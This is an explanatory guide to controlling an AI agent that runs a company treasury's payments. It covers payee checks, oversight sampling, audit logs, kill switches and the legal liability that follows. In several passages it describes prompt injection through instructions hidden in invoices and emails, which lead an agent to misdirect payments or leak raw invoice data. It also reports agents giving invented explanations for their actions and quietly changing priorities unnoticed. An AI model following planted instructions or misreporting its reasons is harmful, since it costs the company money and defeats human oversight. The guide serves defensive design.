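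A good second approver checks a source that the first one didn't. Code can compare the account number with the approved-payee list, and a manager can look at the original order or ask the warehouse whether the goods arrived. A second agent can still help by sending suspicious payments to a person, as long as its approval never releases money.

The logins also have to be separate. An administrator who can change the instructions of both the preparing agent and the releasing agent controls the whole payment, even if preparation and release are separate steps in the software.

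### Matching the limits to the fraud

In a forged change of bank details, a fraudster pretends to be a real supplier and tells the company to pay a new account. The next invoice and its amount are genuine, but the money goes to the fraudster. A £250,000 payment limit would not stop the payment of a £180,000 invoice.

An approved-payee list stops it, provided the list contains account numbers as well as names and the agent can't edit them. When a supplier asks for a change, an employee should call a number that Brackwell had before the request arrived, because the number in a fraudulent email would only reach the fraudster. An incoming call isn't sufficient proof either, because software can imitate a voice. A Federal Reserve speech on such deepfakes (2025) recommends making successful attacks less likely and each attempt more expensive. Calling a known number does both, because the fraudster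 has to compromise the supplier's phone as well as its email.

A false invoice asks for money that Brackwell doesn't owe. The sender may be a new company or a real supplier billing twice, as some sellers did in the Agent Money Benchmark. The payee list won't stop a supplier who is already on it. Code has to match the invoice with an order and a delivery record, and check that nobody has paid it already. Different employees should create the order and confirm the delivery, so that one dishonest person can't supply all the evidence.

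Fraudsters may also keep their invoices below the amount that a manager reviews closely. Randomly checking small payments makes that riskier. If Brackwell checks one in ten small invoices, a fraudster who sends 20 has an 88% chance of having at least one checked.

The third fraud, prompt injection, is possible only because software reads the documents. A fraudster hides an instruction to the agent in an invoice or an email, perhaps where a person wouldn't notice it, and the agent may treat it as an order from its own company. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for American banks, argues that agents shouldn't yet have access to financial accounts because a successful injection could let a fraudster empty one. It calls the models' resistance "not nearly good enough," as quoted in FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*. The institute's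 members would benefit from keeping outside agents away, but its description of the risk is correct.

Newer models may well resist these attacks better, but a treasury should assume that an attack will eventually succeed. It can have outside documents read by a separate agent that has no access to the gateway. That agent passes on only a few fixed fields, such as the supplier's number, the invoice number, the amount and the due date, and code checks them against the company's records. A hidden instruction might still corrupt the amount, but it couldn't add a payee or raise a limit. If Brackwell overpaid, the money would go to a real supplier, who would probably return it.

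| Fraud | Weak defence | Stronger defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forged change of bank details | A limit on each payment | A locked payee list and a call to a known number |
| False or repeated invoice | A payee list alone | A match with the order, the delivery and past payments |
| Instructions hidden in a document | A warning in the agent's prompt | No payment access for the agent that reads the document |
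| Someone posing as the agent | A shared password | A separate, revocable credential with its own limits |

Amount and time limits should back up all of these defences, because they restrict how much Brackwell can lose before somebody identifies a fraud. Brackwell may not get that money back from anyone.

### What tight limits cost

Tight limits can cost very little. Under the £1m daily limit, Brackwell's agent would need three days to repay the £3m overdraft, so the company would pay interest on £2m for one extra day and on £1m for another. After subtracting the interest the cash earns in the subsidiaries' accounts, the delay costs about £575. Raising the limit to £3m would save that amount once, but it would triple what the agent could misdirect in a day.

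Delay costs more when only one person can make a decision. If the treasurer were away for two weeks and nobody else could release a £3m transfer, Brackwell would lose about £8,000. If a supplier offered 2% off a £200,000 invoice for payment within ten days, Brackwell would lose the £4,000 discount if the file went unread until day 11. Naming a deputy solves both problems without giving the agent any more authority.

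An overnight emergency is harder to handle. If the wages need £1.2m and the agent is allowed to bring in only £1m, staff may not get paid without the other £200,000. The gateway should ring someone who can approve the rest, and the company should test this at least once before an emergency. Any increase should apply only to that transfer, because temporary limits often become permanent when nobody remembers to lower them.

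Approval fatigue is probably the most serious drawback, because it can make a strict mandate less safe than a looser one. Suppose the agent sends a manager 40 requests a day and one in a thousand is wrong. She will see a bad request about once every five weeks. Checking each request for two minutes would take her 80 minutes a day. At nine seconds each, the pace of the treasurer in J.P. Morgan's imagined morning, she would finish in six minutes but probably wouldn't check much.

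Brackwell can reduce the number of requests without loosening the limits that matter. Transfers between its own accounts don't need her approval if they are within the £1m allowance. She can release routine supplier payments as one file after code has matched them, with new payees, changed details and unusual amounts listed separately at the top. For each of these exceptions, the screen should show the original document and the reason the code flagged the payment before it shows the agent's recommendation.

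*Agent-to-Agent Finance* argues that the economic value of such systems comes from expanding what a company can safely delegate rather than from giving the agent as much freedom as possible. When a limit costs Brackwell money, the treasurer should look for a check that makes the action safer before she raises the limit. For example, if managers spend hours on invoices from 20 regular suppliers, better delivery records would let code clear most of them. A higher payment limit would save the same hours but wouldn't catch false invoices.

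## Supervising the agent and stopping it

Authority limits cap what Brackwell can lose to a bad transfer, but someone still has to notice that the transfer was bad. A person can check each action before it happens, check it afterwards while it can still be reversed, or step in only when an alarm goes off.

### Before, after or only on an alarm

Having a person approve each action in advance is the safest form of oversight and the most expensive. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an employee of the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70–75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent. The figure is second-hand and treasury work differs from customer service, but a company that approves every action will probably lose much of the saving it expected from the agent.

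Reviewing the agent's actions afterwards doesn't hold them up. It works only until an action becomes irreversible, and that moment varies, so each review needs its own deadline. If the agent takes £300,000 too much from a subsidiary on Tuesday, the treasurer has until the subsidiary pays its wages on Thursday to send the money back. She can correct a ledger entry without wider consequences until the directors sign a certificate that depends on it.

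Intervening only when an alarm goes off takes the least time, but alarms catch only what somebody anticipated. Kyriba's *Agentic finance*, a guide from a treasury software company, describes an anonymised European treasury whose agent began to treat some transfers between group companies as low priority. No policy covered this and no control flagged it. The treasury director learned of it from an internal audit, eight weeks in.

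| Action | Can Brackwell undo it? | Form of oversight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast or draft report | Yes, by deleting it | Alarms, plus a sample |
| Transfer of up to £1m between its own accounts | Usually the next working day, if the cash is still there | Review the same morning |
| Larger transfer within the group | Usually, but a subsidiary could miss its wages first | Approval in advance |
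| Payment to a regular supplier | Often, through a refund or credit | Approval in advance, as one file |
| Instant payment to a new payee | Mostly not | Approval in advance by two people |
| Drawing on the revolver | It can repay, with interest and perhaps a charge | Approval in advance |
| Signed loan amendment | Only if the lenders agree | Approval in advance |
| Certificate or public filing | It can correct the document but not unsend it | Approval in advance, with signatures where required |

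In a composite story in Kyriba's guide, an agent finds a possible $14m shortfall overnight and responds with three transfers between group companies and a drawing on the revolver. A treasurer could reverse the transfers in the morning, but the company would already have asked its lenders for money. The gateway should therefore evaluate each action separately, even when they belong to one plan.

SAFR, a framework backed by Singapore's central bank, checks each action an agent proposes and then lets it through, lets it through with a flag for monitoring, sends it to a person or rejects it, according to Fintech News Singapore. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, so adopting it doesn't by itself satisfy any rule.

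### What a random sample misses

Suppose the agent takes 600 actions in a night. Most are small, such as matching a receipt to an invoice, and a few are transfers or prepared payments. Three contain errors. A reviewer spends an hour checking 30 actions picked at random, or 5%, at two minutes each.

Chance of missing all three = (570 × 569 × 568) ÷ (600 × 599 × 598) = about 86%

To have a 90% chance of including at least one error, she would have to check 321 actions, which would take nearly 11 hours.

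Random samples are better at exposing a persistent fault. If the agent makes three errors every night, the chance that 20 nights of samples miss them all is under 5%, but the agent will have made 60 errors by then.

She can do better if she ranks the actions by expected loss, which is the amount times the chance of an error times the share Brackwell wouldn't get back.

| Action | Amount | Share lost if wrong | Chance of error | Expected loss |
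| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transfer from a listed subsidiary to the parent | £900,000 | 1% | 0.1% | £9 |
| Usual monthly payment to a regular supplier | £20,000 | 50% | 0.1% | £10 |
| Payment to the same supplier at nine times the usual amount | £180,000 | 50% | 2% | £1,800 |

A ranking by amount alone would put the transfer first. The share lost measures how irreversible the action is. An error is more likely when something is new, such as the payee, the amount or the type of document. The chances of error are guesses at first, but rough guesses are enough because only the order of the ranking matters.

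Suppose the reviewer now checks the 24 actions at the top of the ranking and six random ones from the remaining 576.

| Chance that the ranking puts an error in the top 24 | Chance of missing all three errors |
| --- | --- |
| 4% (no better than random) | 86% |
| 30% | 33% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 70% | 3% |

Even a mediocre ranking makes the same hour of work far more useful. But the table assumes the three errors rank independently. If they share a cause, such as one misread clause, they may all look small and familiar and end up near the bottom of the ranking. The six random checks are meant to catch errors of that kind.

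### How often reviewers notice

So far the reviewer has recognised every error she looked at. In experiments, people miss many of them.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed the automatic checks, and in two it passed them despite containing a defect. Although the researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality, participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects. When they missed one, they rated their confidence in their work 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't.

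If Brackwell's reviewer also recognised only 39% of the errors she looked at, her chance of missing all three errors would rise from 12% to 51%, even with a ranking that puts half the errors in the top 24.

A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The drop is still a concern for a treasury, where weeks may pass between visible errors.

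*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested having people approve an agent's actions in advance. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send the file. The request looks harmless because the recipient is on the approved list and the file name is ordinary. The researchers split 80 unpaid volunteers into four groups and gave each person 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

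| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

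More information was associated with fewer unsafe approvals. The benefit of the new layout is less certain. The adjusted difference between the last two rows favored it by 7.9 points, but the interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The researchers also hadn't preregistered their analysis.

Unlike these volunteers, Brackwell's manager knows her suppliers. But half of the requests they reviewed were unsafe, while she might see one bad request in a thousand and pay less attention. Software did better than the volunteers in a separate test. When Hossain and colleagues let their monitoring program block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. This supports letting the gateway refuse any unsafe request that code can recognise.

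Some users respond to approval fatigue by switching approvals off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files. User review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the agent's actions had gone through on automatic approval. Users who approve actions automatically may still oversee the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users use automatic approval more but also interrupt their agents more often.

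An approval rate can't show whether reviewers are checking the agent's work. In Kyriba's composite story, the team had approved all 23 of the agent's recommended transfers with a single click each. The agent may have been right every time, or nobody may have looked. Business Today's *The most underrated AI investment* suggests training reviewers on cases with planted errors, and Brackwell could plant some in the daily review too. If a reviewer catches six out of ten, her catch rate is about 60%, although with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from 26% to 88%. The gateway must recognise the planted payments and block them even if she approves them.

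Reviewers also tend to agree with an answer they have already seen. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists this tendency, called anchoring, among the obstacles to oversight. For the few largest items, the reviewer can write down her own figure before seeing the agent's, as the treasurer does in the shadow test.

### The record an auditor needs

COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) is the most directly relevant guidance on controls. COSO is a committee of five American accounting and auditing organisations, and many companies build their financial controls on its framework. The guidance recommends treating a model's output as a claim that needs evidence.

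COSO also distinguishes relying on AI from using it. If an agent matches ledger entries to documents and a manager approves the matches after looking only at the agent's output, the company relies on the agent. The company then needs to keep the prompt, the configuration, the model version, the reasons for its choice of sample and evidence that the control worked. If the manager redoes the matching for a sample and documents her review, COSO accepts that the company may need less evidence about the agent.

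For a £1m transfer that Brackwell's agent makes at night to save the wages, the record might look like this.

| Part of the record | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Data the agent saw | Saved copies of the balances, with the bank's 02:55 timestamps, and the payroll file due at 06:00 |
| Instruction in force | The full text of the prompt and the mandate, with version numbers |
| Model version | The exact model, its settings and the tools it could use |
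| Action | £1m from account A to the parent, requested at 03:04, with its reference and the result of each gateway check |
| Approval | The standing permission that covered it, or the approver's name, the time and what her screen showed |
| Bank confirmation | The bank's acceptance, then the matching lines on both companies' statements |

The record should also include requests the gateway refused and occasions when the agent decided to do nothing. The gateway writes the record, and the agent can't edit it. SAFR calls for a tamper-evident log. One way to build one is to store a digital fingerprint of each entry in the next, so that an entry altered later no longer matches its fingerprint.

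The agent's explanation also belongs in the record, but only as a comment. A language model writes an explanation as it writes any other text, by producing words that fit the context, so they may not describe what led to the action. Suppose the agent writes that it left subsidiary B's cash alone because B had wages to pay. If the log shows that the agent never had B's payroll data, it made the reason up. Even if it had the data, the reason is possible but unproven.

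Brackwell could rerun the case 20 times with the payroll file and 20 times without it. If the agent leaves B's cash alone equally often in both sets, the wages probably weren't the reason. This test would show only how the agent tends to behave, not what happened that night. J.P. Morgan imagines an audit log with a "replay button", but that couldn't prove the reason either. Hossain and colleagues' monitor avoids the problem by recording the agent's actions without using its account of them.

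### The morning handover and the alarms

At 8am the treasurer should receive a short report that ordinary code has compiled from the bank and gateway records. It starts with the current balances and how far they differ from the forecast. It then lists the night's transfers with the latest time she can reverse each one, followed by any payment whose status is unknown. Finally, it lists anything the agent postponed, failed to do, or tried to do and couldn't. The agent can add comments but shouldn't write the report, because it could leave out its own mistakes.

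She or her deputy signs the report before the day's first payment cut-off. The report arrives even after a quiet night, so a missing report means something is wrong.

Some problems can't wait until 8am.

| Alarm | Example of a trigger | Automatic response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unusual payee | The agent prepares a payment to an account Brackwell has never paid | Hold the payment for the morning |
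| Repeated attempts | The gateway refuses the same transfer three times in an hour | Suspend the agent's bank access and ring the person on duty |
| Inactivity | The forecast puts the main account past its limit by 9am and the agent proposes nothing within 30 minutes | Ring the person on duty |
| Old data | A bank balance is more than two hours old | Block transfers that depend on it |

Inactivity is the easiest failure to overlook because it produces no transaction to inspect. GPT-5.4's runs in EnterpriseArena ended in bankruptcy this way, and a check that the software was running would have found nothing wrong. The alarm therefore has to compare what the agent has done with what the forecast requires. Old data is also easy to overlook. J.P. Morgan argues that a treasury system that processes bad data unnoticed for hours does more damage than one that stops.

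Alarms also fail when they go off too often. One that wrongly flags 1% of the 600 actions produces six false alarms a night, and the person on duty will soon silence her phone. The phone should ring only when waiting until morning would be expensive. Brackwell should also trigger each alarm once a month to check that someone answers.

### Stopping the agent

To stop the agent, somebody has to block its requests at the gateway, cancel its credentials at every bank and shut off its email account. Telling it to stop isn't enough, because it may misread the message or a second copy may be running. Anyone in the treasury should be able to stop the agent without asking permission, but restarting it should take two people. An unnecessary stop usually costs Brackwell £575 a day or less in lost interest savings. It costs more if the agent was about to transfer money to cover wages, so the person on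 duty must be able to make that transfer herself.

She then has to deal with the payments already under way.

| Where the payment is | What to do |
| --- | --- |
| Waiting at the gateway | Delete it |
| Scheduled at the bank for a later date | Cancel it before the bank's cut-off |
| Sent to another Brackwell account | Let it arrive, then return it if necessary |
| Sent instantly to an outsider | Ring the bank at once and ask it to try to recover the money |
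| Status unknown | Ask the bank, using the payment's reference, and don't send it again |

The bank may still make scheduled payments after it has cancelled the agent's login, and these are the easiest to forget. Responding quickly matters for an instant payment because the recipient may move the money on within minutes.

Messages to lenders need the same treatment. Suppose the treasurer offers to accept a covenant maximum of 3.15, then discovers that the agent overstated EBITDA and stops it. Brackwell's true leverage is 3.18, so it would breach the new covenant from the first day. Under English law, a company can generally withdraw an offer until the other side accepts it, but the withdrawal has to reach the other side. She should phone the lenders the same day and confirm the withdrawal in writing. Someone should also check the outbox for scheduled emails and correct any wrong figures the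 lenders have already received.

Staff should copy the agent's logs and notes before anyone restarts it or asks it what happened, since a new session may overwrite them. An update may have caused the fault. In one of COSO's case examples, a supplier's update made a contract-reading tool less accurate, and the legal team restored the old version within 24 hours. Brackwell can do the same if it has kept the previous version and its test results. Otherwise the agent stays off until someone has found the cause and the agent has passed a replay of that night. It should then restart with lower limits.

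### Working by hand

Doing the agent's 600 nightly actions by hand would take 20 hours at two minutes each. The fallback plan therefore has to list the payments that can't wait, which at Brackwell are wages, taxes, loan interest and the suppliers who would stop deliveries if paid late. A fixed sweep at the bank, with generous buffers, can move cash while the agent is stopped. Matching receipts to invoices can wait a few days, though the forecast will become less accurate.

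The people who take over from an agent may be out of practice. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that reviewers can gradually lose the skills they need to check an agent's work, which are the same skills they would need to replace it. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The study compared only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the result suggests that supervising software that manages cash won't maintain a treasurer's own skill at it.

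The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Singapore government agency IMDA, recommends that staff keep their basic skills, and COSO recommends periodically redoing reconciliations by hand. Brackwell could run one working day a month without the agent. Staff would build the cash position from the bank statements, prepare the payment file and fill in a practice request to draw on the revolver. The agent could do the same work in the background, without access to the bank, so that staff can compare the results afterwards.

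At least one of these days each year should be unannounced and fall when the treasurer is away. Her deputy will need a bank login that still works, a list of accounts and phone numbers stored outside the agent's systems, and a recent copy of the forecast. If the wages file isn't ready until 4pm and the bank's cut-off is 3pm, Brackwell needs to fix the fallback before it gives the agent any more work.

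## Who answers for what the agent does

Brackwell's agent may agree to something, pay the wrong person or send the lenders a false figure before anyone stops it. Nobody can sue the agent, because it has no legal existence, and it owns nothing. The loss falls on Brackwell, its bank, its lenders or the software vendor, depending on which rules apply. Most of these rules leave the loss with Brackwell. The examples below assume English law unless otherwise stated.

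### An unwanted loan amendment

Suppose the lenders offer a lower margin in return for a covenant maximum of 3.0, as in the loan example. The agent, which somebody has allowed to send its own emails, replies "Agreed", and the treasurer finds out the next morning.

In law, an agent is a person with authority to act for someone else, such as an employee who orders steel for Brackwell. If she exceeds her authority, the company can hold her responsible and can sometimes escape the contract, particularly if the supplier knew her limits. Software isn't a person, so it can't be an agent in this sense. Courts and legislatures generally treat it as a tool and attribute what it does to whoever uses it.

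The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999, applies this approach in the United States. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, two companies' programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or reviewed the terms, as the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* confirms for that state. A program and a person can also form a contract. According to the drafters' comments, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine, so Brackwell could not defend itself by saying that nobody there had read the email.

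Section 14 leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary law. A related section lets a person who makes a mistake while dealing with a program avoid its effect, if the program gave no chance to correct it and the person reports it promptly, returns what they received and hasn't benefited. A company whose own program makes the error can't use that section and has to rely on the general law of mistake.

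The United Nations trade law commission (UNCITRAL) adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. The law covers systems that can give different outputs for the same input, as language models do. It is a template, so it binds nobody until a country enacts it. Under article 7, a system's action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. In its guide, UNCITRAL (2025) suggests identifying that person by looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. So even if a vendor ran the agent on its own servers, the acceptance would most likely be attributed to Brackwell.

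Under Article 7, any procedure the parties have agreed takes precedence over this rule, so Brackwell has a way to protect itself. Loan agreements normally require amendments to be in writing and signed. The UK Supreme Court enforced such a clause in *Rock Advertising v MWB* (2018), so the agent's one-word reply probably wouldn't change the loan. But in *Neocleous v Rees* (2019), an English judge accepted an automatic email footer as a signature on an agreement to sell land, and an agent that writes from the treasurer's mailbox would use her footer.

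Brackwell should therefore agree with its lenders that no message from the agent's address makes or accepts an offer, and that only named people can sign. Standard wording may become available later. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) proposes terms for contracts between businesses, but the European Law Institute had not approved the May draft.

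### If the other side noticed the mistake

A company has a better chance of escaping a contract if the other side knew something had gone wrong, but the rule is narrower than it sounds. The Singapore Court of Appeal considered it in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, had failed to update several of its systems. In April 2017 its platform ran short of orders, closed out some customers' positions and automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer. The seller was B2C2, a trading firm whose program had a fallback price of about 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the normal rate according to the Asia Law Network. Quoine reversed the trades and B2C2 sued.

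B2C2 won. The majority held that a mistake voids a contract only if it concerns a term and the other side knew about it. The customers' mistake was to assume that the platform would work properly, which didn't concern a term, since their orders had gone through at the price the software was meant to accept. B2C2 didn't know of any mistake either. Since no person had decided on the trades, the judges examined what B2C2's programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the trades. He had set the fallback price mainly to protect his firm and hadn't planned to exploit anyone's error. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have allowed a court to set the contract aside if the mistake would be obvious to a reasonable person, according to the Singapore Law Review's *Algorithmic Contracts*.

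Brackwell's case could depend on whether the agent's mistake is about a term or an assumption. If the agent means to offer 3.15 but types 3.05, and the lenders know it is a slip, they can't hold Brackwell to 3.05. But if the agent accepts 3.0 because it has overstated EBITDA, and the bank notices and stays silent, Brackwell would still be bound by the covenant under the reasoning in *Statoil v Louis Dreyfus* (2008), an English case that the Singapore Court of Appeal relied on. In that case, an employee settled a claim after using the wrong date for the unloading of a ship. The other side noticed the error and said nothing, and the settlement still stood.

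*Quoine* concerned programs that always give the same output for the same input, so the judges could trace the trade back to the programmer's intentions. But no programmer decided how a language model should answer this particular bank. A court might look at the treasurer instead, because under the judgment, what the person running a program learns before the contract forms also counts. This could help or hurt Brackwell. If the treasurer saw that the bank's software was quoting a margin of 0.2% instead of 2% and let her agent accept, her knowledge would count against the company.

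The Model Law's optional article 8 is broader than the majority's rule. Under it, the other side can't rely on an action if the company using the software could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew or should have known that the company didn't expect it. Article 8 would help Brackwell if its agent accepted a covenant maximum of 0.3, which no company with its debts could meet. It probably wouldn't help with 3.0, because the lenders proposed that figure and some borrowers would accept it. UNCITRAL also considered a rule on how to determine what a company knows or intends when software acts for it, but left the question to judges.

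### A payment to a fraudster

Liability for a payment depends first on whether the customer authorised it. Suppose a fraudster convinces the agent that a supplier has changed banks, and a manager releases £180,000 to the new account. Brackwell authorised that payment, even though it was deceived, so it generally bears the loss. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a bank must normally carry out its customer's clear instruction even if a fraudster tricked the customer into giving it. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse many victims of such fraud, up to £85,000 a claim, but the scheme covers consumers, small charities and very small businesses, and Brackwell is too big to qualify.

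If a thief steals the gateway's login and sends the money himself, the payment is unauthorised. Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 and the EU directive they are based on, the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next working day, unless the customer was fraudulent or grossly negligent. But a bank and a company of Brackwell's size may agree to drop the rules on who must prove authorisation and how much of the loss the customer bears. Banks often put this opt-out in their terms for large customers, so the treasurer should look for it before she counts on a refund. The EU has agreed on a successor to the directive, but until that takes effect, this opt-out remains.

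A payment triggered by hidden instructions in an invoice falls between these two cases. The agent uses its genuine login, but nobody at Brackwell wanted the payment. The bank would argue that it received an instruction in the agreed form, and Brackwell would argue that it never consented. No court seems to have ruled on this. English law forbids a bank to act on an instruction from a company's human agent if the bank has reason to think that person is defrauding the company, but it is unclear whether the same applies to compromised software. The Bundesbank has called for clear rules on how payment law should handle decisions based on probabilities.

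American law is more detailed. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs business wire transfers, starts from the security procedure that the bank and its customer agreed on, such as a code or a second approval. A fraudulent order counts as the customer's own if the procedure was commercially reasonable and the bank proves that it followed the procedure in good faith. The bank must also have complied with any written instructions from the customer limiting which orders it may accept.

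A judge decides whether a procedure is reasonable by considering the customer's usual payments and stated wishes, the alternatives the bank offered and what similar banks use. If the customer turns down a reasonable procedure, picks a weaker one and agrees in writing to be bound by it, the weaker one counts as reasonable. The customer can still shift the loss to the bank by proving that the thief didn't get in through the customer's staff, systems or information. This is difficult to prove if the thief used malware on the customer's computer.

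Patco, a construction company in Maine, lost about $589,000 to six fraudulent transfers in 2009, and its bank recovered about $243,000 of it. The bank asked security questions on every transfer over $1, which gave malware many chances to record the answers. The bank's software rated the transfers as highly unusual, but nobody at the bank reviewed them or called Patco. In *Patco v People's United Bank* (2012), a federal appeals court held that the bank's security procedure wasn't commercially reasonable. The court did not decide what duties Patco had.

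Choice Escrow, a Missouri company that held money for property buyers, lost $440,000 in one wire in 2010. Its bank had offered dual approval, and Choice had declined it in writing because there was sometimes only one person in the office. In *Choice Escrow v BancorpSouth* (2014), another appeals court held that Choice had to bear the loss.

An American subsidiary of Brackwell that let one agent both prepare and release payments would look a lot like Choice. Giving the two tasks to two copies of the agent could be just as bad, because the company would have defeated a sound procedure offered by the bank. A written limit held by the bank, though, can protect the company as well as restrict the agent. If the bank accepted a fraudulent $300,000 order despite an agreed limit of $250,000, the bank couldn't rely on having followed the security procedure as a defense.

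None of this helps with the forged change of bank details, because the company authorised the payment. Article 4A generally lets a bank pay by account number alone unless it knows the name doesn't match. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the payee's name matches the account, but business customers may opt out for batch payments. A treasury that uses an agent should keep the check, even if it slows the batch.

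### A false compliance certificate

Brackwell's directors signed a certificate that put leverage at 3.0, when the cap on add-backs made it 3.18. They can't pass the blame to the agent. Air Canada tried something similar after its website chatbot wrongly told a passenger he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It awarded the passenger C$650.88 because the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

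The case supports the principle that a company answers for what its software tells people, but it is a weak precedent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a comment to other legal scholars, Hedley (2024) calls it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. The passenger was also a consumer, and the Civil Resolution Tribunal didn't expect him to check one part of the website against another. A bank has analysts to check Brackwell's figures and a loan agreement that sets out what happens if those figures are wrong, whereas Air Canada never produced the contract it wanted to rely on.

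Lenders can usually treat a materially false certificate as a default even if the borrower was careful, though many agreements allow some days to correct it. Brackwell could argue that the error wasn't material because 3.18 is still within the covenant. But if its agreement has the pricing grid described earlier, the error also cut its interest by about £40,600 a quarter, which makes that argument hard to win.

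The directors' personal liability to the lenders depends mainly on their honesty. In *Williams v Natural Life Health Foods* (1998), the House of Lords held that a director who gives careless advice on a company's behalf isn't personally liable unless he has taken personal responsibility for it. But in *Standard Chartered Bank v Pakistan National Shipping* (2002), it held a director liable for his own fraud even though he had committed it for his company. Since *Derry v Peek* (1889), fraud has included making a false statement without caring whether it is true. A director who reads the evidence file and misses the cap is therefore probably not liable to the lenders, but one who signs without looking and doesn't care whether the figure is right may be.

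Directors also owe duties to the company. British law requires the care, skill and diligence of a reasonable person in the same role, and more from a director with special expertise. Directors can delegate work but not the duty to supervise it, as the court held in *Re Barings (No 5)*. That case followed the 1995 collapse of Barings bank, caused by one trader's hidden losses. An Australian case, *ASIC v Healey* (2011), is a closer parallel to an agent preparing a certificate. The directors of the Centro property group had approved accounts that classed about A$1.5bn of short-term debt as long-term. Capable staff had prepared the accounts and outside auditors had reviewed them, but the judge held that the directors should have read them carefully enough to see the error.

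Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, is more lenient about oversight. Under the *Caremark* line of cases, which began in 1996, directors are liable for failed oversight only if they acted in bad faith, for example by failing to set up any reporting system or by knowingly ignoring warnings. A board that gave an agent bank access and never asked for reports would risk liability, but directors usually wouldn't be liable for an error that reasonable monitoring missed.

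Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also requires the chief executive and finance chief of any company that files reports with the US securities regulator to certify each annual and quarterly report. They state that they have reviewed it, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that they are responsible for the company's controls and have evaluated them. An officer who honestly didn't know about an agent's mistake has some protection on the statement about falsehoods, but still has to explain why the controls didn't catch it. Under section 906, an officer who wilfully certifies a report knowing that it doesn't comply can be fined up to $5m and imprisoned for up to 20 years. These certifications don't cover loan certificates, and Brackwell doesn't have to make them, though it would if, for example, it listed its shares in New York.

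The EU AI Act adds little here. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, but not managing a company's own cash, borrowing or reporting. The list might cover an agent that decided whether a sole trader could buy from Brackwell on credit, because a sole trader is an individual. Even for uses outside the list, a provider generally has to design a system so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. This duty would matter if Brackwell built an agent that emailed bank staff in the EU.

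### A vendor's faulty update

Suppose an update makes the agent read dates in the American order. It records an interest payment due on 7/6, meaning 7 June, as due on 6 July. The agent leaves the payment out of the June payment file, and the manager approves the file because every payment in it is correct. Brackwell misses the few days' grace that lenders usually allow, and the default costs it £750,000, the same as the covenant breach in the loan example.

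Brackwell has to settle with its lenders first and then claim from the vendor. The Model Law leaves that claim to other law, so Brackwell's contract with the vendor largely decides it. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) note in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms cap liability at twelve months of fees, with exceptions. If Brackwell pays its vendor £60,000 a year under a similar cap, it can recover at most 8% of its loss. Many contracts also exclude indirect losses, and the vendor may argue that a lender's charges are indirect.

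A vendor that sells software for £60,000 a year can't reasonably promise to cover unlimited losses in its customers' treasuries. But Brackwell could ask for a higher cap for specific failures within the vendor's control, such as installing an update without the agreed notice. It should also secure the right to return to the previous version and to obtain the vendor's logs, which it may need as evidence for a claim. In Britain, a court can strike down an unreasonable cap in a vendor's standard terms under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, but the Act excludes many international supply contracts.

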